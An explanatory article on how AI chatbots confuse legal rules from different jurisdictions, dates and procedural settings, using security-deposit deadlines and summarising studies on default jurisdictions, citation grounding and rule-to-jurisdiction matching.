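# How AI models mix up legal rules from different places, times and procedural settings

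## Why a true legal rule can be the wrong answer

The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often answer a legal question with a real rule that does not apply to it. The rule may be the law of another country or state, come from a version of a statute that has lapsed or has yet to take effect, or apply only to another kind of court case. This error can be called conflation. It is harder to catch than the better-known error of inventing a court decision, because a reader who looks up the rule will find it.

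When a tenant moves out of a flat in Los Angeles, the landlord has 21 days to return the deposit or account for what he keeps. In Seattle, in Washington State, the landlord has 30 days. A chatbot that tells a Seattle tenant "21 days" is wrong, even though that is the correct deadline in California. The tenant may then send an angry letter on day 22 to a landlord who is still within the deadline. Telling a Los Angeles tenant "30 days" would leave her waiting nine days longer than she has to.

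### Places, persons and dates

A national legislature makes rules for a whole country. In a federal country such as the United States, each state also makes its own, and counties and cities add theirs. Most of the law that people meet in private life is made below the national level. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots' legal answers for Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They observe that very little law is truly international, and that the rules on families, jobs and tenancies change at national and often at local borders.

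State law sets the deadline for returning a deposit. In California, section 1950.5 of the Civil Code, reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), requires the landlord to send an itemised statement and return the balance no later than 21 calendar days after the tenant has vacated the premises. California Courts' public self-help page, *Guide to security deposits in California*, gives the same figure. In Washington, the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 59.18.280* (Revised Code of Washington) allows 30 days, starting once the rental agreement has ended and the tenant has left. If a tenant moves out on 10 March but pays rent until the agreement ends on 31 March, California's 21 days run from 10 March and Washington's 30 days run from 31 March.

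Even within one state, the rule can depend on the type of rental and the city. Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 59.20.180*, a landlord who rents out a space for a mobile home has 14 days to refund any deposit due. Washington has no statewide limit on the size of a deposit for a flat or house, but according to Tellus, a company that publishes guides for landlords, Seattle limits deposits and move-in fees together to one month's rent.

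A rule's scope is the places, dates, persons and kinds of proceeding to which it applies. Legislatures often write the scope into the rule itself. California's section on deposits covers only residential property that the tenant uses as a dwelling. It limits deposits to one month's rent, but some landlords with no more than two rental properties and four units in total may take two months' rent, unless the tenant is a service member. The limit does not apply to deposits collected before 1 July 2024. A duty to photograph the unit at the start applies only to tenancies that begin on or after 1 July 2025. A one-line summary that omits these conditions is easier to read but false for many tenants.

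A new rule may also be approved months before it takes effect. California's governor approved AB 414 on 6 October 2025, according to GovBuddy's *AB 414*. Under the bill, landlords who receive deposits or rent by electronic transfer must normally return the deposit the same way, according to the California Department of Real Estate's *Real Estate-Related 2025 End-of-Year Chaptered Bill Summaries* (2025). Most Californian bills take effect on the following 1 January unless they set a different date. On that timetable, a chatbot that described the duty as current law in November 2025 would have been wrong, because the duty would not have applied until 1 January 2026.

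Legislatures also amend rules that are already in force. Washington's deadline for ordinary rentals was 14 days in Justia's *2011 Washington Code* (2011). An undated copy of the same section, Casemine's *Wash. Rev. Code § 59.18.280*, has 21 days, and the current text has 30. Under the principle of non-retroactivity, courts generally apply the version that was in force when the relevant events took place, even if the law has changed by the time they hear the case. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 2016 guarantee that comes before a Chinese court in 2023, two years after a new code took effect. Likewise, the 14-day deadline generally governs a Washington tenancy that ended in 2011, even if someone asks about it today.

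Court decisions also have a scope. Judges in the United States and other common-law countries follow earlier rulings, but only some of those rulings are binding authority, which a court has to follow. The US Supreme Court's reading of a federal statute binds every court in the country, and a state's highest court binds that state's lower courts on state law. Outside that state, the ruling is persuasive authority at most, so a judge in Washington may adopt the reasoning of a Californian decision or ignore it. The regional federal courts of appeals, called circuits, sit between the federal trial courts and the Supreme Court, and each binds only the federal courts in its own region.

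A court can also overrule an earlier decision, which then loses its legal force but remains in law libraries. In 2022, the Supreme Court overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, ending the test that courts had applied to abortion laws for thirty years. Thousands of pages still describe the old test as good law.

Within each of these categories, rules can be substantive or procedural. Substantive rules determine what people owe each other, such as the return of a deposit. Procedural rules, such as the $12,500 limit on what an individual tenant can sue for in California's small claims court, govern how a court deals with the claim.

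### What a model has to go on

A language model learns by predicting the next word across a very large collection of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that hold whatever it can recall without help, and then stops. The text ends at a cutoff date, but the law keeps changing. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) trace two opposite errors to this mismatch in *Asking For An Old Friend*, a study of German statutes. A model may give a stale answer, based on a version of the law that the legislature replaced after the cutoff. Or it may show newer-law bias and apply the current version to facts that an earlier one governs.

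Text in the training data often doesn't make the scope of a legal rule clear. In the online template *Sample Letter* from the Tenants Union, a tenants' group in Washington, the tenant demands the deposit within 21 days under RCW 59.18.280. The group's *deposits faq* gives 30 days for the same section. A model trained on both, and on the old statute texts that legal databases keep, has 14, 21 and 30 days in its training data for the same section number, often with no date nearby to show which figure is current.

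Training data also contains more text about some places and periods than others. Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024) describes tests of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and PaLM 2, with more than 200,000 queries to each. The models made more errors about lower courts than about the Supreme Court. Among the circuits, they did best on the influential Second and Ninth and worst on those in the middle of the country. They also did worse on the Supreme Court's oldest and newest cases than on those from the later twentieth century. The models and their error rates are long out of date, but the researchers suggest that much-cited cases appear more often in training data, and that explanation would apply to any model that learns from the same kind of text.

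Retrieval is one way around the training cutoff. Before the model answers, a search system finds documents in a database and adds them to the model's input. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare the difference to that between a closed-book and an open-book exam. If a user asks what year the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, a model on its own must rely on what it learned in training, while a model with retrieval can take the year from the case record. If the legislature changes a statute, the operator only has to update the database.

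Most search systems, however, choose documents by how well their text matches the question, and Washington's 14-day, 21-day and 30-day versions have almost the same wording. A statute from the wrong state can match nearly as well as one from the right state. Such problems help explain why the three commercial research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested gave false or wrongly sourced answers to 17% to 33% of queries, even though all three used retrieval.

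### What counts as conflation

Legal rules and questions both have a scope, meaning the places, situations and dates they cover. The Seattle tenant's question covers a place (Seattle), a kind of tenancy (an ordinary flat) and a date (the day the tenancy ended). A rule governs a question only if the rule's scope includes the question's entire scope. A model conflates when it answers with all or part of a rule that doesn't fully cover the question, as if that rule governed it.

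An answer counts as conflation only if it presents a rule from another setting "as the rule for T". "In California the deadline is 21 days, and other states differ" is true wherever the tenant lives, but "Your landlord has 21 days" is a claim about her own landlord and is false if she lives in Seattle. T depends on the tenant's circumstances, not on what she typed, so a chatbot can conflate rules even when nothing in the conversation shows where she lives. Calling the answer a conflation does not settle whether the chatbot is to blame, though it could have avoided the error by saying "in California".

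Many questions don't name a place. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) lists four ways a model can respond to such a question: ask which country the user means, compare several countries, keep to general principles, or answer from a single legal system. Answering from a single system without saying so is a silent default, and the system chosen is the model's default jurisdiction. (A jurisdiction here is a place or legal system with its own law.) In the paper's example, a user in Germany or China asks about unemployment insurance without naming a country, and the model answers with American rules. The paper calls this danger institutional-framework misselection.

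A model can swap two places' rules only when its answer covers both. For example, a tenant who has rented in both Los Angeles and Seattle asks how long a landlord has to return the deposit in each city, and the model replies that California allows 30 days and Washington 21. Both numbers are right, but the model has assigned each to the wrong state. Anyone who checks only that "21" and "30" appear in the reply will mark it correct.

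Blends are harder to spot because part of the answer is right. Suppose the tenant who leaves on 10 March, under an agreement that runs to 31 March, lives in Seattle. A model that combines Washington's 30 days with California's starting point, the day she leaves, will set the deadline at 9 April, using a rule that neither state has. The correct deadline is 30 April, because in this case Washington's 30 days run from the end of the agreement.

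Overgeneralisation presents one place's rule as if it applied everywhere, as in "Landlords in the United States must return deposits within 21 days." It can be hard to distinguish from a silent default. If the whole answer is "21 days", the reader can't tell whether the model assumed California law or treated the figure as universal. A follow-up question about a second state may show which it did.

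An answer can use the law of the right place but from the wrong date. For someone who leaves a Seattle flat today, "14 days" is wrong because it is the rule from 2011. For a dispute that dates from 2011, "30 days" is wrong because it is today's rule. An answer can also apply a rule too early, such as using AB 414 in November 2025, before it took effect.

*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the same facts under the law of China, California and Germany. Its wrong answer options are based on several of these kinds of mistake, including rule swapping and overgeneralisation. In one case, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. Under Chinese law, the contract's validity may depend on ratification by the minor's guardian. Under German law, the contract may need the legal representative's consent beforehand or approval afterwards. In California, the minor may be free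 to cancel it. The Chinese and German rules are similar enough that a model could swap them without anyone noticing, and an answer that said the Californian contract needed a parent's approval would sound sensible to most people.

### Neighbouring errors, and things that are not errors

Fabrication means citing a case, statute or quotation that does not exist, so there is no rule R whose scope a model could confuse. Fabrication gets most of the attention because it has embarrassed lawyers in public, but *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) notes that courts have also sanctioned people for citing real authorities that do not support the point.

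*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests that invented citations can be rare. Of 5,140 numbered citations by 15 models, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real norm that did not support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to a norm that does not exist. The model that invented the most did so in 5.8% of its citations. An automated judge sorted the citations, and it agreed with a team of three legal reviewers in 91% of cases on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation. The 45.2% does not measure conflation, because it groups citations of a repealed law with citations of the neighbouring article in the right code.

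Figures like these are hard to compare because researchers define the same terms differently. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), which compares Saudi Arabia's data protection law with the European Union's, counts an article as fabricated if it does not exist, has been repealed, or exists but is the wrong one. It reports fabrication rates of 60% to 77% for direct requests for an article of the Saudi law. The nearest Colombian figure would be 46.8%, which combines wrong and non-existent norms, rather than 1.6%.

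*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 errors, with separate entries for a source that does not exist and a real source that the model applies wrongly. It also lists "jurisdiction error", which means that the model chose the wrong court. "Jurisdiction" here means a court's power to hear a case rather than a place with its own laws.

Citing a real source for the wrong rule is not always conflation either. When Curran and colleagues asked what happens in Sydney if a defendant flees before trial, one of the models they tested answered that the court may issue a warrant, and cited section 176(1) of a New South Wales statute on the administration of sentences. That section exists, but it covers offenders who ask the Supreme Court to review the revocation of their parole. The model cited the wrong section for its warrant rule, but it did not apply the parole rule to the defendant,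 so it did not confuse the scope of the two rules.

A model may conflate legal rules because it doesn't know the right one, but it may also know the right rule and fail to use it. For example, a model that can state Washington's rule on request may still give the Seattle tenant California's. Asking for the rule on its own helps distinguish the two causes. Huang and colleagues did this with nine models and Chinese civil law. When asked whether a provision came from the new Civil Code or from an older statute, the models were right 88% to 100% of the time. When they had to pick the provisions for real cases under the older statutes, all nine scored below 25%. Some drop was to be expected, because recognising a provision in a multiple-choice question is easier than choosing it from a set of facts. But the same models scored above 70% on cases under the new code, where they had to do the same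 choosing. Missing knowledge is therefore a poor explanation for most of the failures on older cases.

Lawyers often cite law from other jurisdictions, and properly so. If no Washington court has ruled on a question about deposits, a model may report what a California court decided and add that a Washington judge could find it persuasive. That answer correctly states where the ruling applies. If the model left out that the ruling came from California, it would be conflating the two states' law. Persuasive authority doesn't help with the deadline, since Washington's legislature has set one and a judge there cannot choose California's because it seems fairer.

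Courts also disagree with one another, and a model that reports the disagreement accurately may still not answer the question. "The circuits differ" can be a complete answer about the country as a whole, but it is an evasion when the question is about one circuit that has decided the point. *Hallucination-Free?* includes a question about a single circuit, asking whether federal disability law in the Sixth Circuit requires employers to accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Reporting a disagreement can also be false. In tests by Magesh and colleagues, the commercial research tool Lexis+ AI described the Eleventh Circuit as undecided on what an employee must prove about cause in a certain kind of retaliation claim, and cited rulings on both sides. A recent controlling decision had settled the point, and the rulings against it were older, came from lower courts and had been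 superseded.

### Right answers with the wrong source

Magesh and colleagues grade legal answers in two steps because an answer can be right while its support is wrong. They first grade an answer as correct if it is factually right and relevant, incorrect if it contains anything false, and a refusal if the model declines to reply. They then grade the sources of correct answers. A correct answer is grounded if it cites legal documents that apply to the question and support its main claims, ungrounded if it cites nothing for those claims, and misgrounded if the model misreads a cited source or cites one that does not apply.

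The paper's example is the statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The statement is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right, and misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a 1966 decision about police questioning. The paper counts an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded. Ungrounded answers are merely incomplete, since they make no false claim about any source.

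Computer scientists usually call an answer "grounded" if it keeps to the documents the system supplied, whether or not those were the right documents. By that standard, a tool that retrieves section 1950.5 for the Seattle tenant and copies out "21 days" has given a fully grounded answer. Magesh and colleagues reject this standard for legal work because a lawyer needs the law that governs the case. They count it as an error when a model cites documents from the wrong jurisdiction, even if the search supplied them.

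They give two arguments for being this strict. First, if a link to a real document were enough, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would never hallucinate, which is absurd. Second, a real but inapplicable case is harder to catch than an invented one, which a reader can detect when a search finds nothing. To catch the inapplicable case, the reader has to open it, read it, work out what authority it has and compare it with the claim, and a link makes this checking less likely. They concede that groundedness may come in degrees, and that a lawyer might still find an overruled case a useful place to start. That is fair for lawyers, but not for a tenant who is drafting a letter to her landlord rather than starting a research project.

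Suppose a Los Angeles tenant asks how long her landlord has to return her deposit, and the model answers "21 days", citing RCW 59.18.280. The number is right, but the answer is misgrounded. It is also conflation, because the model has presented Washington's rule as California's. The number is right only because the two states once had the same deadline. Washington's is now 30 days, so if the tenant looks up the current section, she will find that it contradicts the advice. If she relies on the older text, she may count the 21 days from the wrong date, because she will be using Washington's starting point. The landlord can also object that the statute has no force in California.

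Zhou and colleagues measured how often agents, which are models that plan, search and use tools over several steps, reach right answers through bad legal reasoning. Among correct answers to objective questions on Chinese law, 68% came with at least one error of legal substance along the way. The questions were hard, because the team had kept only those that six other models failed on every attempt. The figure is a reason to distrust tests that mark only the final answer. However, it covers every kind of legal error, from a forgotten exception to an invented fact, so it doesn't measure how often agents mix up rules from different places, times or procedural settings.

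If a model tells the Seattle tenant only "21 days," it may have given her California's current rule or Washington's former one. Both errors are conflation, but the first is a mistake about place and the second is a mistake about time. Limiting the search to Washington law would fix the first but might not fix the second. The model may also have guessed. Unless the answer includes a citation or a detail that belongs to only one of the two rules, it does not show which error occurred.

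Graders can mark a correct citation wrong if the law changes before they check it. Curran and colleagues asked a model the deposit question for a Los Angeles tenant who had waited 45 days. The model answered 21 days and cited section 1950.5(g)(1). The graders found the deadline in (h)(1) and marked the answer as a minor hallucination. But an older text of the section, still on the website of the Santa Clara County Superior Court, has the 21-day rule at (g)(1). Subdivision (g) now contains a duty to take photographs that begins in 2025, so the deadline probably moved from (g) to (h) in the amendment that took effect on 1 January 2025. Curran and colleagues tested models from late 2024, so the citation may have been correct when the model gave it.

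## Which country's law a chatbot assumes when none is named

A worker in Manchester asks a chatbot, "How many days of paid leave am I legally entitled to?" If she works five days a week, British law gives her 28. US federal law guarantees private-sector employees none. She doesn't say where she works, so her question has no single correct answer.

Researchers call a question underspecified when no one can tell what it means without more context. The title of *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) is an example, since the answer depends on which championship and which season. In that study, leading models did significantly worse on underspecified questions than on complete ones. They improved when the researchers rewrote the questions to include the missing context and kept the same correct answers, which suggests that many errors came from a lack of context rather than a lack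 of knowledge.

A chatbot will not mislead the worker if it asks where she is, compares countries or keeps to general principles. But one that assumes American law without saying so will answer "None", which would be right in Texas but could lead her to miss 28 days off.

### The audit of seven models

Wang and Suresh tested which country's law models assume. They wrote 60 short prompts that named no country, statute or agency, on subjects such as income tax, unemployment insurance and data protection. They gave each prompt, in both English and Chinese, to four models from American developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B).

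They also varied the system prompt, the standing instruction that an operator places before the user's message. They used either no system prompt, a request for a helpful, direct and concise answer, or a demand for a single best answer. A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 answers without seeing which model had written each one, and recorded the country whose institutions each answer described. The annotator used separate labels for answers that covered several countries without settling on one and for answers that gave only general principles.

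The table combines Wang and Suresh's separate figures for American and Chinese models. Each row covers 420 answers.

| System prompt | Language | US rules | Chinese rules | Another single place | Several places | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| None | Chinese | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Helpful, concise | English | 25.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 28.1% | 45.2% |
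| Helpful, concise | Chinese | 1.4% | 45.2% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 43.6% |
| Single answer | English | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Single answer | Chinese | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

With no system prompt, models defaulted to Chinese law about twice as often as to American law. They mostly answered English prompts with comparisons or general statements. Asking for a concise answer hardly changed how often they settled on American rules.

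Asking for a single answer tripled the share of English-language answers that assumed American law, to 74.5%. The share of Chinese-language answers that assumed Chinese law rose only from 51.0% to 53.3%, because many of those answers stayed general. An operator who tells a chatbot to commit to one answer therefore removes the comparisons that would have shown a reader in Manchester or Toronto that the rule varies.

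The country whose law the models assumed followed the language of the prompt rather than the developer's country. Under the single-answer instruction, the Chinese-developed models gave American rules in 81.1% of their English answers, compared with 69.6% for the American-developed models.

Across all three conditions, GPT-5.4 gave American rules in 25% of its English answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 43%, Llama in 49% and Gemini in 54%. In Chinese, none of the four did so in more than about 2% of answers. Among the Chinese-developed models, Qwen3-8B used Chinese rules in 38% of its Chinese answers, DeepSeek-Chat in 48% and Qwen3.5-9B in 68%. Under every system prompt, all seven models gave Chinese rules more often in Chinese and American rules more often in English.

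### Limits of the audit

The audit gave the same label to answers that opened with "In the United States" and answers that described American rules without naming the country. Only the second kind can be conflation, so the 74.5% is not a rate of conflation. The audit also had no label for clarifying questions, so it did not measure how often models asked them.

The prompts are all noun phrases, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", that read like encyclopedia headings and invite an overview. Few people would type one to find out what their employer owes them. A question about one's own pay calls for a figure, which may push a model towards a single country, much as the single-answer instruction did. But real users also give clues, such as a currency or a city, and can correct the model in their next message. The prompts are therefore useful for revealing a default, though they are a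 poor basis for estimating how often people encounter it.

The wording of the prompts also contains clues about place, so a model may be responding to more than the language. The English prompts have "labor" and "labor unions" where a British writer would use "labour" and "trade unions". The Chinese prompts are in simplified characters, the standard script in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. One of them, on administrative appeals, uses *xingzheng fuyi*, the name of that procedure in mainland Chinese law.

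Wang and Suresh do not claim to have isolated the effect of language, noting that translation changes the wording and that companies may add hidden instructions to the models they serve. They suggest two possible causes, which their experiment cannot separate: English training text comes disproportionately from American settings, and so may the human feedback that developers use to refine their models.

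The labelling is a smaller worry. A second bilingual coder relabelled 150 answers and agreed with the first on 83.3% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.78. Disagreement on that scale could shift the shares in the table by several points, but it could hardly explain why 51.0% of answers in Chinese applied Chinese rules, compared with 3.6% of answers in English.

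The small number of models matters more because it leaves the size of the effect uncertain. For the American-developed models with no system prompt, switching from English to Chinese raised the share of Chinese rules by 42.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 17.1 to 65.0. The direction of the effect is secure for these seven models and two languages.

### American answers in other languages

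*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026), a larger test covering twelve languages, put 44 questions to 32 models without naming a place. The questions included the legal drinking age, the emergency phone number and the length of parental leave. Bilingual annotators had collected the correct answers for 49 places where people speak those languages.

A local answer can match the American one by coincidence. To correct for this, the team subtracted the share of local answers that were the same as the American answer from the share of replies that included the American answer. In languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of replies, against 26% expected from coincidence alone, an average excess of 24 points. The excess ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4.

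Much of that excess is harmless as far as conflation goes, because in 17.5% of replies the model gave the correct local answer and added the American one. Asked in Korean for "my" international phone code, for example, a model listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan, labelled by country. Two other patterns are more serious. In 8.7% of replies, the model gave an answer that suits the United States and only some of the places where people speak the language, such as "911" as the emergency number for a question in Spanish, which works in Mexico but not in Spain. In 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one. For example, when asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, a model gave the date for the American one.

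Differences in method may explain why these results seem to clash with the audit, where American rules almost never appeared in Chinese. Wang and Suresh recorded only the main country in each answer, while Mor-Lan and colleagues counted any American answer, even one in a list, and averaged over eleven languages.

The excess for law was 5 points, but that category has only three questions, on jaywalking, paid vacation and pepper spray. Questions about the drinking age, parental leave and turning right at a red light are in the "State and Country" category, which also includes non-legal matters such as the national anthem and had an excess of 30 points. The low figure for law is therefore weak evidence that legal questions are safer.

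The same team compared models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Tuned models listed more answers per question, which made them fairer to small countries that share a language with large ones. The extra answer was often the American one, so tuned models also gave American answers more often.

Unlike the two studies above, *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used questions from real users. It checked whether GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite defaulted to American laws, institutions or norms when an English query didn't indicate a location. The models did so in 9.1% of answers without web search and 13.1% with it. Search significantly reduced the problem only for Gemini. An automated judge graded the answers, and in a check against human labels across all the study's criteria, it caught 75% of the failures. Many of the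 queries, such as "Foods high in protein", depend little on the country, so the rate for questions about local law is probably higher.

### Whether the default is a reasonable guess

Defaulting to one country's law is defensible if the guess is usually right, because most users then don't have to say which country they mean. Most people who write in simplified Chinese live in mainland China, and a human clerk who got a question in that script might also assume that mainland law applies.

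Mor-Lan and colleagues' findings give this defence some support. Among countries that share a language, those with more speakers had more of their answers represented, though population explained only about 41% of the variation. In Spanish, the models favoured the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras, Bolivia and Nicaragua. But the overrepresentation of the United States in languages other than English is difficult to justify in this way, because someone who asks in Indonesian about the drinking age is unlikely to be asking about American law.

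The defence is also weaker for English than for Chinese, because English speakers live under so many legal systems. Wang and Suresh cite a report of accountants correcting chatbot advice that had applied American tax rules to Canadians. The best guess also depends on who uses the chatbot. If few people in mainland China can reach it, its Chinese-speaking users would be largely in Taiwan, Singapore and emigrant communities, and mainland law would usually be the wrong choice for them.

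Even if a chatbot usually guesses the right country, its errors fall unfairly on a minority of users. Suppose that 95% of its Chinese-speaking users live in China. If it assumes Chinese law without saying so, it gives the other 5% the wrong country's rules every time they ask about tax, rent or wages. Many of them are migrants and students who write in Chinese because it is easier, and they may know too little about local institutions to notice, as a native might, that an answer mentions the wrong agency.

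A chatbot can use better evidence than language to guess which country's law applies. According to *Location, Location, Generation* (2026), Gemini defaults to the country of the user's network connection, whatever location the user has declared. That would help a Chinese speaker in Berlin, but not a Berlin tenant with a dispute over a flat in Vienna. Knowing the country is also not enough in the United States, where the deadline for returning a rental deposit depends on the state.

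Earlier conversations can also reveal the user's country, but a chatbot may fail to find them. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,936 queries whose proper answer depends on something the user revealed in a past chat on another subject. On the 895 hardest, which include all the queries about location, a standard search of the chat history put a revealing conversation among its top five results less than 1% of the time. The team deliberately made the search hard by choosing revealing chats that looked unlike the query and surrounding them with chats that looked like it. Ordinary histories should be easier to search, but a chatbot's memory feature doesn't guarantee that the model will use what the user once told it.

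Supplying the user's location automatically can affect answers that have nothing to do with place. *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that five models, when told where the user was, sometimes worked the location into their answers to prompts for which it was irrelevant.

### Asking, or stating the scope

A chatbot can ask where the user is if nothing in the conversation indicates it. ChatGPT often does this when a question clearly depends on place. *Location, Location, Generation* reports that, with no declared location, it responded to 63% of "near me" questions by asking for a city or postal code. A question about paid leave contains no such phrase, so the model has to infer that the answer depends on local law.

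*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions. Prompting alone does not reliably fix this. When Li, Wu and Meng (2026) tried it in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing fact.

They propose training with two rewards instead. The first measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. For a tenant who wants her deposit back, the reply "Seattle" makes "30 days" far more likely, while "a two-bedroom flat" barely changes its probability, so the model learns to ask about the city. The second reward depends on whether the original question was ambiguous, and teaches the model when to ask.

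Wang and Suresh warn that frequent questions from a chatbot slow the conversation and may burden newcomers who do not yet know the local terms. Long comparisons of many countries are hard to read. User studies have yet to measure how serious these problems are.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published guidelines for how its models should behave, tells them to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. The model should generally attempt an answer and mention what further information would help, unless a mistake would be too harmful or the request is too unclear. If a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume Rochester, New York, and invite a correction. Replying only with a question about which Rochester the user means counts as a violation. If a user asks for the roster of "the giants", a name that several sports teams share,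 the model should ask which team unless it already has a clue. OpenAI adds that its released models do not yet fully follow the document. It has since revised the guidelines twice, most recently in August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* list no change to the advice on clarifying questions.

None of those examples concerns the law, but the weighing carries over. Let *p* be the probability that the model guesses the right place, *W* the cost to the user of a wrong answer, and *A* the cost of answering a question. Asking is better than a silent guess when

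(1 − *p*) × *W* > *A*.

About one American in nine lives in California. If a tenant somewhere in the United States asks when her deposit must be returned, a chatbot that assumes she lives in California will be wrong about eight times in nine. Ignoring states that share California's deadline, asking where she lives is worthwhile even if a wrong deadline is only slightly worse for her than having to type "Seattle". Asking only for her country would not be enough, since "the United States" leaves fifty possible states.

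Stating the scope reduces the expected harm from a wrong guess. If the tenant overlooks the words "in California" with probability *m*, that harm falls from (1 − *p*) × *W* to (1 − *p*) × *m* × *W*. Wang and Suresh recommend putting the scope at the beginning of the answer, where readers are least likely to miss it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which examines AI research agents, treats giving an answer with a stated assumption as a different behaviour from giving one with no sign that information is missing.

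A chatbot can also answer and ask in the same reply: "In California, the landlord has 21 days. Other states differ, so which one are you in?" This gives a tenant in California her answer immediately and lets a tenant in Seattle know that she doesn't have hers yet. For a deadline that varies this much, this is better than the Rochester approach of making one guess and offering to correct it, because no single state is a likely guess.

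Once the user has named the country, the model still has to apply that country's rule. Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated their questions with the country stated. American answers made up a larger share of the errors in the more accurate models.

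## Attaching each rule to the right legal system

A company that sells online memberships in Shanghai, Los Angeles and Berlin asks an AI model what happens if a 16-year-old buys one. The question names all three places, but the model still has to recall three rules and assign each to the right legal system, a task called rule-to-jurisdiction matching.

Yang and colleagues built CrossLex to test this. They chose 55 legal issues that arise in China, California and Germany, from contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. For each issue, they recorded each system's rules, the provisions behind them and their usual outcomes. They then wrote seven sets of facts per issue, 385 in all, without mentioning any place. A language model turned the facts into questions, and 6,149 questions passed the subsequent checks.

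### Three tasks on the same facts

A single-system question asks for the outcome in one place, such as whether the 16-year-old's contract binds her under Californian law. A joint question covers all three places, and each answer option gives a conclusion for every one. For the membership, the right option might combine the guardian's ratification in China, the minor's right to cancel in California, and the legal representative's consent or approval in Germany. A wrong option might swap the Californian and German conclusions. In a matching question, the model gets a pool of separate conclusions and has to assign one to each place. It scores only if all three assignments are right.

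Yang and colleagues also ask for sources and compare them with an answer key. The citation score for a question, *F*, combines precision (*P*), the share of the model's citations that are in the key, with recall (*R*), the share of the key that the model cites:

*F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If the key has two provisions and the model cites one of them plus two others, *P* is 1/3, *R* is 1/2 and *F* is 0.4. A measure called Grounded Joint then averages these scores over all *N* questions, but counts only those the model answered correctly:

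GJ = (1/*N*) × Σ *cₙ* × *Fₙ*,

where *cₙ* is 1 if the answer to question *n* is right and 0 if it is wrong. Perfect citations earn nothing under a wrong answer, and a right answer with no valid citation also earns nothing.

The table gives the results for the seven largest models, in per cent.

| Model | Single system | Joint | Matching | GJ, single system | GJ, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
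| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 | 59.6 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 34.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 62.7 | 66.6 | 32.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 | 59.8 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 | 46.1 | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.8 | 86.6 | 30.4 | 48.5 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 | 50.4 | 8.0 |

GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 score almost the same on questions about one legal system, but their scores differ by 43 points when they have to match each rule to the right system. Yang and colleagues conclude that knowing legal rules and keeping those of different systems apart are distinct abilities, and that many models have only the first.

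They tried two remedies, retrieval and fine-tuning. The retrieval tool identified the legal system in question and searched for matching words only in that system's provisions, but this raised Grounded Joint scores only a little. Fine-tuning small models on CrossLex questions improved citations and Grounded Joint scores substantially, and some of these models came close to much larger ones or passed them.

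The gain from fine-tuning may not carry over to other law. Yang and colleagues put all questions about one set of facts in either the training data or the test data, but the same legal issue could appear in both. A model could therefore train on one minor's purchase and be tested on another's, with the same three rules and the same provisions to cite. With only 55 issues, it could memorize much of the answer key. A test on issues absent from training would show whether it had learned to distinguish legal systems.

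### Legal confusion or unusable answers

The near-perfect scores on single-system and joint questions are partly due to how the team chose the questions. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 first answered each one without seeing the answer key. The team kept a question only if all three models agreed on the answer and cited acceptable sources. Legally trained reviewers then checked the remaining questions. Filtering by model agreement removes questions that strong models find hard, so 99.6% is a poor estimate of how often GPT-5.6 gets ordinary legal questions right.

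The filter also covered the matching questions, which makes the low matching scores harder to explain. GPT-5.5 had agreed with two other models on these questions, yet its successor, GPT-5.6, failed more than half of them. GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored lowest on matching among the six 2026 models in the table, although one would expect the filter to favour them because their predecessors did the filtering.

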